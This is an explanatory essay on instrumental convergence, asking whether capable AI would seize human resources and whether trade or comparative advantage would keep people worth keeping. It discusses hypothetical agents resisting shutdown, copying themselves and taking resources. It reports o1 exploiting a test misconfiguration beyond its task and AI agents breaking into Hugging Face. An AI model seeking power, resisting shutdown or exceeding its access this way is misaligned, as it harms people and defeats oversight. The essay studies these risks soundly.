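In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do a lot of harm. His example was a robot designed only to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he expected it to resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It could do all this wanting only to win at chess, because more computers would let it examine more moves and it couldn't win if it were turned off.

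Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals take matter, energy and computing power, and that having more of these usually allows a better result. An agent that tries to get the best expected result will therefore try to get more of them, whatever its goal.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to have goals we like, but we can still guess some of the means it would seek. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare this to playing against a strong chess program, where you can be fairly sure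 who will win even though you can't predict the program's next move.

The resources within a machine's reach would include some that people live on. If the machine didn't care about people and could take these resources easily, it would presumably take them along with the rest.

### A model of when an agent takes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this argument into a mathematical model. The universe consists of separate regions, and each region is in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. Its utility, a number that measures how far it has achieved its goal, is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

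U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of the first region and U₁ is the value the agent places on it. The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. If U₁ is the same whatever happens in the first region, the agent is indifferent to that region.

The model also includes what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and eventually yields more. Building solar panels is a rough example, because the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them.

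Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems about cheap lunches:

1. If a cheap lunch is available in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it doesn't interfere with the agent's other plans, at least one of the best plans takes resources from that region. The agent wouldn't mind taking them.
2. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
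3. This remains true for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it. If the region matters by at most 5 and the agent could gain 8 elsewhere, it takes. If it could gain only 3, it may leave the region alone.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and gives one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1011, and a second region reads 0000. An agent that cares only about the second region burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the second region into 1111.

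An agent that cares about our region also interferes with it. If it values a 1 in our region twice as much as a 1 in the other, it burns a bit in the other region to turn our 1011 into 1111. The agent counts this as an improvement, but people may have preferred the 0. Some of the worst outcomes for people might come from a machine that cared about something in our region other than our welfare.

An agent in this model has three reasons to leave a region alone. It may value the region as it is more than what it could gain elsewhere with the region's resources, taking the resources may use up more than it would yield, or the agent may have no use for them. The model doesn't show how often any of these would apply to a real machine. It also assumes that the agent knows the results of all its actions, and it treats other agents as part of the regions they live in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge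 that real systems have to rely on approximations, and that their model can't show when such a system would start to behave like the agent they describe.

### Made of atoms

Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized the argument in a 2008 book chapter about AI and global risk. He wrote that the AI does not hate or love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

In 2016, on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, Yudkowsky restated this as a point about opportunity cost, which is what you give up by using a thing one way instead of another. A machine that only wants paperclips would have to give up some paperclips to leave you alive. Caplan agreed, but he was less worried than Yudkowsky, mainly because he doubted that AI would suddenly get far ahead of people.

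Taken literally, the remark about our atoms gives a machine a poor reason to kill us. An adult's body contains very roughly 200 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, about as much as two square metres of a sunny solar farm generate in a year. The rest of the living world isn't much better as fuel. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rough figures, everything alive on an average square metre of land contains about as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in ten days. The elements in our bodies are also common elsewhere. A machine would gain far more from the land we use than from our bodies. The remark is more convincing if "atoms" stands for everything people use.

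Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same idea in their 2025 book when they argue that people are almost never the most efficient means to an AI's ends. The online supplement on the If Anyone Builds It website gives an example based on Schmidhuber's old proposal to give superintelligent AIs the overriding goal of finding simple explanations for everything they observe. He expected such AIs to value people because they produce science and art, which also reward a taste for simplicity.

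Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with this goal could do much better without us. It could build machines that turn a short number into a long, complicated sequence and then reveal the number, which would be a very simple explanation of the sequence. The AI could make thousands or millions of times more such discoveries per second this way than by talking to people.

They recommend asking how an agent could get even more of what it wants if it wanted nothing else. The answer may be unpleasant, as it was in a 1970s experiment by the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues, who bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups whose numbers stayed low. Some of the resulting beetles laid eggs less successfully, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that ate larvae, rather than simply eating less, as one might have hoped.

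This is a good test of any proposal to give an AI one overriding goal, but it is less informative about an agent with many goals that limit one another. Heylighen expects any intelligent agent to have many such goals. People do, and they don't usually sacrifice the rest for one of them.

### Sparing a little sunlight

Optimists often reply that the solar system is so large that machines could leave Earth alone at almost no cost. Suppose machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. They could leave a gap so that sunlight still reached us. Earth has a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, a distance we can call d. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius d:

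πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. In a 2024 thread, republished as MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he would need some reason beyond your asking for it. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random in gifts of $77, he could make only about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

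Yudkowsky adds that a machine that did care about us wouldn't need a large solar system to support us. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing our food in fields takes far more light, because crops turn only a small part of it into food, but a caring machine could still spare that much.

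Rich people do give small sums to strangers, because many of them care slightly about people they have never met, and this weakens the comparison with Arnault. Yudkowsky allows that Arnault could spend the $77 "if he wanted to", and says that the outcome depends almost entirely on this condition. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the thread, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepts his conclusion for superintelligences that don't care about people. But a machine would not have to care much to give up so little. If it valued our survival even a billionth as much as all its other projects combined, it would leave Earth its sunlight.

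Training on human writing might leave a machine with that much concern. Yudkowsky himself expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred wants, and one of these might involve people. But a machine with a slight taste for human conversation might keep only a few people talking in a small room, or be just as satisfied with recordings.

Even a machine with no concern for us might find that taking the light wasn't worth the risk. If covering the gap carried a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that destroyed everything the machine had, it would lose more on average than it gained. But leaving the gap would also take effort, because Earth moves and the collectors would have to keep getting out of its way. A permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit would avoid this but lose r/d of the Sun's light, or about 43 parts in a million. The same share of Arnault's wealth would be about $7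 million. The machine might also worry about what the people it had spared would do next.

### Would machines go to space?

Schmidhuber expects AIs to leave for space because most resources are there. One of Caplan's readers similarly commented that killing people is an inefficient way to get resources and that an indifferent AI might just as plausibly ignore us and leave.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a machine able to use both Earth and space would compare having both with having space alone, so it wouldn't leave Earth alone just because space holds more. A shopkeeper who opens a much larger shop in the next town keeps the first one if it still makes money. To show that machines would leave Earth alone, we would have to show that taking its resources as well would make them worse off.

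Machines that left Earth might also not go far. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about the Sun as raw material for computers, notes that the Sun is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The next star is about 4.25 light-years away. So a machine that left Earth in search of energy might start with the Sun, which people need to survive.

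Earth's resources would also matter most at the beginning, because everything the machine could use before its first launch would be on Earth. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies only to a machine that can already collect almost all the Sun's light. When the machine's collectors in space received as much light as Earth does, Earth would still account for half the total. If the total then doubled every year, Earth's share would take about 30 years to fall to 4.5 parts in ten billion.

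A patient machine might still leave us alone during this early period. Suppose that avoiding land where people live would halve the size of its first factories. If its industry doubled every year, it would reach each later stage only a year late, which would hardly matter to a machine with plans for the next million years. But if it had a rival willing to use the land, it could lose the whole solar system by falling a year behind. Competition between machines could therefore be bad for us even if each would have been content to wait. Fortunately, machines would also be most likely to still need human help during this period.

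### When does more stop being better?

Some goals are satiable, meaning that an agent can achieve them completely and then has no use for more resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, similarly distinguish having fun tonight from maximising pleasure, which has no limit in time or space.

Some insatiable goals have diminishing returns, so each extra unit of resources helps less than the one before. An agent with such a goal is risk-averse, because a loss would set it back more than an equal gain would help it.

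Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources and people have 10. If it tries to take our 10, it will probably succeed, but a disaster might leave it with only 20. The table compares three machines. The first values every unit equally. The second has diminishing returns, so it values its resources at the square root of their amount. The third has a satiable goal and needs only 100 units. The last two columns show the average value of trying to take the 10 units.

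| Machine's goal | Leaves people alone | Tries, with a 10% risk of disaster | Tries, with a 1% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 100 | 101 | 109.1 |
| Diminishing returns | 10 | 9.89 | 10.43 |
| 100 units are enough | 100 | 92 | 99.2 |

When the risk is 10%, only the first machine tries to take our resources. When the risk falls to 1%, the machine with diminishing returns does too. Diminishing returns therefore protect us only while taking our resources is risky or requires a lot of resources. The satiable machine gains nothing from our 10 units, but it might still attack us in self-defence. If leaving us alone meant a 2% chance that we would reduce it to 20 units, leaving us alone would be worth 98.4 to it on average, while attacking at a 1% risk would be worth 99.2.

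In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) suggests that developers could make AI systems risk-averse or give them bounded utilities, which limit how much value any amount of resources can have. A bound makes huge gains less tempting, but it doesn't necessarily make a goal satiable. A machine's utility could keep rising towards the limit without reaching it, in which case the machine would still take our 10 units if it could do so without risking or giving up anything.

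Goals can also be harder to satisfy fully than they sound. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* mentions a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. A brick could hold the button down, but somebody could move the brick, so the machine might build a wall around it and then guard the wall. If the machine cares about even the tiniest chance of failure, it can always use more resources to make failure slightly less likely.

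The MIRI essay gives two reasons to expect insatiable machines even if satiable ones are possible. The first is commercial. If an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, its developer would call it a failure and build another. The second is that a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to serve it.

The essay's main evidence is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model was supposed to break into software and find a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. A mistake in the test's setup gave o1 access to the system that ran the software, and o1 used it to start a new copy with a command that revealed the text. o1 was impressively persistent, but its goal was satiable, since there was only one text to find. Companies have good reason to build AI that keeps trying until it finishes a job, but less obvious reason to build AI that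 can never finish one, though some might ask it to make as much money as possible.

### What critics dispute

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence supports such alarming conclusions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that its defenders tend to run together:

1. Certain things, such as money and power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
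2. A wide range of intelligent agents would try to get these things.
3. They would try to get so much of them that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad thinks the arguments for danger need the third claim but mostly support the first. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

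The best-known mathematical argument also doesn't establish the third claim. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. They prove that, in a technical sense, the best plan for most goals is to keep options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room that leads to any of three other endings. If we assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings at random, the best one lies through the room three times out of four, so most such agents would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that most agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

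Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a place an agent can never leave. Dreamland has many states, but in each the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If there are ten such states and three other endings, the same way of counting suggests that most agents would choose to count sheep. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but if it's right, the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do. He also points out that developers don't choose goals at random. He wants to help old ladies across the street, and although there are many more ways to harm them, that doesn't mean he could easily have wanted to harm them instead.

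In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that agents' desires are random and still gets a less alarming result. He finds that such agents would tend to leave less to chance, keep their current desires and preserve their options. But he doesn't think they would be more likely than not to choose to acquire resources.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between having some gold and going without it. A random desire is as likely to favour one as the other. But resources are normally useful for what they let you do later. If having the gold would let the agent choose among three later outcomes, and going without it would leave only one, an agent with random desires would need the gold to get its favourite of the four outcomes three times out of four. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise this sort of objection to Gallow's paper, saying that it is mostly about single decisions, while the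 dangerous cases involve a series of them. Thorstad draws a different lesson from the paper. He argues that getting rid of people might reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer agents to deal with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim that agents will seek power contains some truth but may not help much in predicting what they do, because we can't always say which of an agent's options would give it more power. For example, whether a copper mine or a research laboratory would give a machine more power may depend on what it wants to do next. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes only the claim that rational agents will protect their current goals, and the argument about resources doesn't depend on that claim.

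Thorstad also questions whether capable AI would misunderstand its goals so badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. That is some evidence that language models understand what people mean, but a model's answers about what it would do are weaker evidence than its behaviour. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have agreed, if asked, that breaking into a company is wrong.

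Thorstad finds it plausible, but not especially novel, that an indifferent agent would strip our region of its resources. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. He adds that developers could make an agent value the human region highly, and the model would then predict that resources would flow towards us. That's true, but the developers would also have to make the agent value the right things about our region, or it might change the region to suit its own values, for example by turning our 1011 into 1111.

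Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the more alarming view against another critic, Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme power is often no more useful to an agent than moderate power, and that taking control of humanity would have downsides as well as benefits. They reply that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Even if such an AI had better ways to achieve its goal, it could also seek power, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways. They describe their argument as credible rather than established. It relies heavily on the AI being so far ahead of us that it could easily disempower us.

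### Useful resources and resources worth taking

The two sides might agree more if they always separated whether resources are useful to a machine from whether they are worth taking from people. Your neighbour's car would be useful to you, but you probably have several reasons not to steal it, including that you can buy your own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly note that a resource's value to an AI depends on the alternatives and on how hard it is to get.

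A machine's alternatives protect people less as it becomes able to pursue more of them at once. Suppose a machine could use 16 units of resources to seize some farmland that would yield 30, or use 10 to build a solar farm in a desert that would yield 25. The farmland would leave it 14 units better off, and the desert 15. If it could manage only one project, it would choose the desert and leave the farmers alone, but if it could manage both, it would do both and gain 29. The farmers would then be safe only if seizing their land took more than 30 units, or if the machine valued leaving them there at more than 14.

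## Would trade make people worth keeping?

A machine would have a reason to leave farmers on their land if they could do something useful for it. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, so a machine that was better than people at every job could still gain from their work. Some optimists conclude that very capable machines would rather trade with us than get rid of us. Ricardo's argument is sound, but it shows only that trading can be better than working alone. A machine might gain more by using the land and energy that keep a person alive than by trading for that person's work.

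### How the worse producer can still help

Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 50 units of maintenance, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 2 units of maintenance. The AI is far better at both. But the AI gives up 2 units of research for each unit of maintenance it does, while the person gives up only half a unit. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in maintenance.

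Now suppose the AI needs 2 units of maintenance, the person wants research, and they trade at a price of 1 unit of research for 1 unit of maintenance. After an hour, they have:

| | AI's research | AI's maintenance | Person's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 96 | 2 | 1 |
| They trade | 98 | 2 | 2 |

Any price between 0.5 and 2 units would leave both better off. Comparative advantage doesn't determine where in that range the price falls. At 0.51, the person would end up with 1.02 units, hardly more than by working alone.

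The trade can still benefit both sides as the AI improves. If the AI became ten times as good at both jobs, it would still give up 2 units of research for each unit of maintenance, so the same rate of exchange would suit both sides. If it improved only at maintenance, to 200 units an hour, both sides would give up half a unit of research for each unit of maintenance, and neither would gain from trading. If it improved at maintenance beyond that, the person would do better to sell research instead. So some trade could benefit both sides unless they give up exactly the same amount of research for each unit of maintenance.

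### Smith's argument from scarce computing

The best-known use of this idea is in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024). The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work. His reason, given in the 2026 repost, is that computing power will always be limited at any one time, and people don't need any of it to think or lift things.

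He gives the example of an hour-long doctor's appointment, in which an AI could produce $1,000 worth of value and a human doctor only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn doing something else.

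Many of Smith's readers replied that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He answers that cheap AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do, so using AI as a doctor would always mean giving something up. If the average income were $10 million a year, people might readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

Smith is right that AI's time would never be free. But few people, however rich, would pay a human $2,000 for an appointment if a better one with an AI cost $50, unless they particularly wanted to see a human. His argument holds only if AI's time stays expensive compared with what it costs a person to live.

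Smith himself describes how this could fail. People don't need computing power, but both people and AI need energy. If AI's owners could turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Letting people starve could then be profitable. He points out that markets have had similar effects before. In the late 1800s, for example, growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India.

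He doubts that this will happen with AI, partly because energy is only one limit on computing. Another is the cost of chip factories, which doubles every four years according to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. He now reads his essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, replies that this is a different argument. Smith began with an economic reason why people would always have good work and ended by trusting governments not to let them starve. Newman hopes that governments won't let people starve, but he points out that economics no longer guarantees this.

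### What else could the same land and energy do?

The AI and the maintenance worker illustrate Smith's exception. Her work saves the AI 4 units of research an hour, so even if the AI paid her nothing, it would gain at most 32 units from her eight-hour day.

The world uses about 40 kilowatt-hours of energy per person per day, including fuel for heating, transport and industry. Suppose the AI needs 10 kilowatt-hours to run for an hour, roughly what a server with eight leading AI chips uses. With the worker's share of energy, it could run for another four hours a day and do 400 units of research, more than 12 times what her work is worth to it. Her work would be worth more to the AI than her energy only if it needed more than 125 kilowatt-hours to run for an hour.

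Her land would be even more valuable. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land in a sunny place could generate about 550 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for 5,500 units of research. This ignores the cost of the panels, but they would have to be extremely expensive to reverse the result.

The AI would also need chips to run on. If it had no spare chips, extra energy would be useless to it, and the worker's 32 units would be a real gain. Smith has this situation in mind. If chips became plentiful and energy became the limit, the AI would gain more from her energy than from her work, even if she worked just as well.

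*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a similar example, in which you need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you make a video and swap it for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules. But it could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules you used. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with you rather than ignore you, but its absolute advantage gives it a much stronger reason to want your energy.

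### Conditions for both sides to gain

In Ricardo's example, England needed 220 hours of labour to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needed 170. If England made all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they could produce the same total in 360 hours instead of 390. Each country could refuse to trade and keep its own land and workers, so neither would accept a deal that left it worse off.

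A ruler who owned both countries would still gain by making cloth in England and wine in Portugal, but he could pay the Portuguese as little as he liked, however valuable their work. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't protect anyone's share of the gains. The theory assumes that each side respects the other's right to refuse a trade, so it can't be our reason for thinking that machines would respect ours.

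Dealing with people also has to take little of the AI's time. In the example, an hour of the worker's time is worth at most 4 units of research, which the AI could do in 2.4 minutes. If explaining the job and checking the result took longer than that, the AI would be better off doing the maintenance itself. If it became ten times as fast, it would have only 14 seconds. Newman makes this point about ordinary jobs, many of which an AI could finish before we understood its instructions.

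He adds that a worse worker can waste valuable materials. You might let a slow cook make dinner to save yourself time, but probably not a toddler, who could ruin the ingredients. People might also do damage on purpose. At a price of 1, the AI gains 2 units of research from each hour of the worker's time. If it also had a 1% chance each hour of losing 200 units to sabotage, it would gain nothing on average.

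A third condition is that the better producer can't be copied. Smith compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because typing would take time away from making deals. If the venture capitalist could copy himself for less than the secretary's wage, he would have no reason to keep the secretary. Software is easy to copy, so the number of AI workers depends on how fast their owners can add chips and energy. A shortage of chips might protect human jobs for years, but it isn't a good reason to expect them to last indefinitely.

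### Why don't we trade with ants?

People who doubt that machines would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants, which suggests that ants have nothing to offer us. One reply is that ants have plenty to offer, but we can't tell them what we want.

A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. A colony of meat ants can remove perhaps 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, probably more than the weight of the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor. So ants might be able to clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States might charge $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes. We can't get this work by killing them, and we would presumably be glad to pay for it if we could explain the job.

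On this view, ants are useless to us only because we can't communicate with them, and AI systems can already talk to people. Even if we had few skills to offer, a machine could pay us to move out of its way, much as we might offer ants honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house.

The comparison with ants is a useful correction to the idea that the strong have nothing to gain from the weak, but communication may not be the only barrier to trade. An ant that understood our offer might still forget it in five minutes or be unable to plan the work. Similarly, people might understand a machine's instructions but not the reasons for them, which would limit the jobs it could give us.

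Communication doesn't always lead to trade, either. We can communicate with dogs and horses, but we mostly own them. We use what we know about attracting ants to make poisoned bait. South African farmers used to collect rooibos seeds from ants' nests, and though this work was valuable, the farmers didn't need to give the ants anything in return.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that ants would be worth hiring only for jobs they can do more cheaply than our machines. If we could build tiny cleaning robots that cost less than the sugar we'd pay ants, we wouldn't hire ants even if we could talk to them. A superintelligence might eventually be able to replace us in the same way. The defender of the comparison accepts this, but points out that machines could become very powerful before they can do everything we do, so we might still be useful for some time.

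Paying people to move would also do little to make them worth keeping. The machine would never pay more than it would cost to remove them another way, so the offer would shrink as removing them became easier.

### What happened to working horses

Horses show what can happen to workers whose comparative advantage no longer covers their upkeep. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to about 4.5 million in 1959. Since 1890, the number has fallen by about 40% worldwide and about 90% in Europe.

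Horses could pull carts as well as ever. But Smith points out that they needed stables on valuable urban land and people to look after them, and motor vehicles made it more profitable to use that land and labour for other things. At the peak, roughly a quarter of American cropland also grew food for horses and mules, and once farmers had tractors, they could use that land to feed people or other animals.

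The number of American horses fell by about 3% a year on average, slowly enough that owners could have managed much of the decline by breeding fewer foals, though they also sent many horses to slaughter. The population has since recovered to about 6.7 million, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping horses rather than because of the animals' economic value.

The comparison with horses has limits because people, unlike horses, can retrain, buy shares in the companies whose machines replace them, and vote to protect their livelihoods. Optimists have good reason to stress these differences. But retraining helps only while there are jobs that machines can't do more cheaply, and shares and votes help only if people can keep them.

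### What happens to wages when machines can do every job?

Economists have modeled how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can, would affect wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as many small tasks, some of which need much more computing power than others. In its model, machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing power.

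As long as there are plenty of tasks that only people can do, more machines usually mean higher wages. A factory with more robots, for example, has more work for the engineer who fixes them. But automation also pushes workers out of their old tasks and into the remaining ones. If automation moves too fast, there are eventually too many workers for those tasks. Some then have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. This can happen while there are still some tasks that only people can do.

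Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, with the economy growing about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
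| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some very hard ones remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values in the simulations imply a wage of about 1.4 units, which falls to 0.5. Meanwhile, the economy grows by 18% a year in the 20-year scenario. Wages could rise again if machines also sped up research and made everyone more productive.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, wages in the slow scenario peaked after about 10 years and collapsed after 25, even though some tasks still required people. The shortage held back investment in new machines, so automation eventually outpaced that investment.

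In Restrepo's (2025) model in *We Won't be Missed*, workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI arrives as they did before. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as they used to, and be better off. This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land and energy, it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

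The two results are more compatible than they seem, because they use different baselines. Restrepo's is an economy with no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's is one in which machines already make workers more productive. In Korinek and Suh's model, 0.5 is also what workers would earn without machines. So both models allow wages to fall far from their peak without falling below what people could earn on their own.

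In Restrepo's model, workers also can't earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. He cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. A leading AI chip from 2023 can do about 10^15 and rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025, so matching a brain would take between 10 and 1,000 chips and cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the range would be 20 cents to $20. Nobody in a rich country could live on 20 cents an hour, though many people could live on $20.

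Restrepo explains why AGI would eventually do some of the same jobs as people, instead of the two specialising in different jobs like England and Portugal. As the economy grows, it needs more and more of what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy. If only people did this work, the amount they could do would limit the economy's growth, so it would be worth using AGI for it as well. People might keep other jobs, such as in hospitality and live entertainment, because the economy could grow without automating them. Fortune (2026) summarised his argument as most human work not being important enough to replace.

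Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants. If so, the argument gives people a positive wage but very little leverage, because in Restrepo's model labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing grows. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, notes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy "we would not be missed". A self-interested AI that gained so little from our work might give it up to take our land.

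### A model in which people and machines don't trade

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, question whether people and much more capable machines would trade at all. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent decides how to divide its spending between its own products and those of others. An agent keeps the money it spends on its own products, but it gets back the money it spends on others' products only if they buy something in return.

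Cai and colleagues prove that two agents will trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose you get 10 units of benefit from each dollar you spend on your own products and 15 from each dollar you spend on a machine's. The machine spends all its money on your products. If you buy nothing from it, you end up with all the money and get 10 units per dollar. If you spend everything on its products, each of you has half the money on average, so you get 15 units per dollar from half as many dollars, which is equivalent to 7.5 units per dollar from all of them. Buying from the machine would be worthwhile only if you got at least 20 units from each dollar you spent on its products.

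The next example has two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. If every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human, the AIs never buy from the humans. Any money the humans spent on the AIs' products would never come back, so the humans stop buying from the AIs. The two groups end up with separate economies, and the AIs do nothing for the humans.

The result depends heavily on how the model treats prices. Each seller provides a fixed benefit per dollar, so a person can't win customers by charging less, as a cheap restaurant does. The model also doesn't include different kinds of products, which Cai and colleagues leave for future work. That removes the main source of comparative advantage, since the maintenance worker has an advantage because there are two kinds of work. The paper is therefore weak evidence that trade would stop, but it shows that very good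 products aren't enough to keep trade going if buyers can't earn back what they spend.

Separate economies would also be a fairly good outcome for people if they kept enough land and energy to support themselves. They would then be roughly at their no-interaction baseline. The model doesn't include land or energy, so it can't show whether people would keep enough of either.

### Having work, earning a living and being safe

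Comparative advantage is a good reason to think that people could find some useful work, but not that they could live on it. As *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the theory doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who will get the gains. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, even though each of them presumably has a comparative advantage in something.

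The maintenance worker could starve even if nobody broke a law. Her work is worth at most 32 units of research a day to the AI, but her 40 kilowatt-hours of energy are worth up to 400. If she had to buy that energy in a free market, the AI could easily outbid her. She would still have a comparative advantage in maintenance, and might even have a job, but her wages could be too low to buy the food she needs.

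Earning a good living wouldn't make a worker safe from attack. An AI strong enough to take her land might do so if the land was worth more to it than her work, even if it had been paying her well. A retired person can be quite safe without wages in a country with good laws. Wages measure what a person's work is worth at the margin, which is poor evidence of how others would treat that person if they faced no consequences.

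Optimists can reply that machines have replaced workers for centuries without making people worthless. By some estimates, workers have received 50% to 60% of total income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over most of the tasks people did in 1800. Low-skilled workers' incomes have also risen, even as the number of highly skilled people they compete with has grown. But these changes left people with tasks that machines couldn't do, and a skilled worker needs about as much food as an unskilled one. This history is therefore weaker evidence about machines that can do every task and cost less to run than a person costs to feed.

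People might also keep paying other people for their work. Chess players still earn money although computers easily beat them. Econlib gives the example of radiologists, who still talk to patients and judge whether a problem needs treatment, although AI can now read chest X-rays better than they can. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest or judge, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything.

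Restrepo is less sure that we would insist on the human touch. Few parents would keep a sick child away from a much better doctor because it was a machine. Our taste for human services also gives machines no reason to keep people around, unless they happen to share it. A priest and a barber can pay each other indefinitely, but both need food and heating. If machines own the farms and power stations, somebody in their town has to sell something that machines want.

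Owning resources would probably protect people better than working. If the maintenance worker owned 80 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, she could live on half and sell the rest for up to 400 units of research, at least 12 times as much as she could earn from her job. High energy prices would make her rich instead of starving her. Restrepo argues that even if wages fell, the total income from work, land and other scarce resources besides computing would rise, and people own those resources today. The households in Korinek and Suh's model also own the machines, so they grow richer while their wages collapse.

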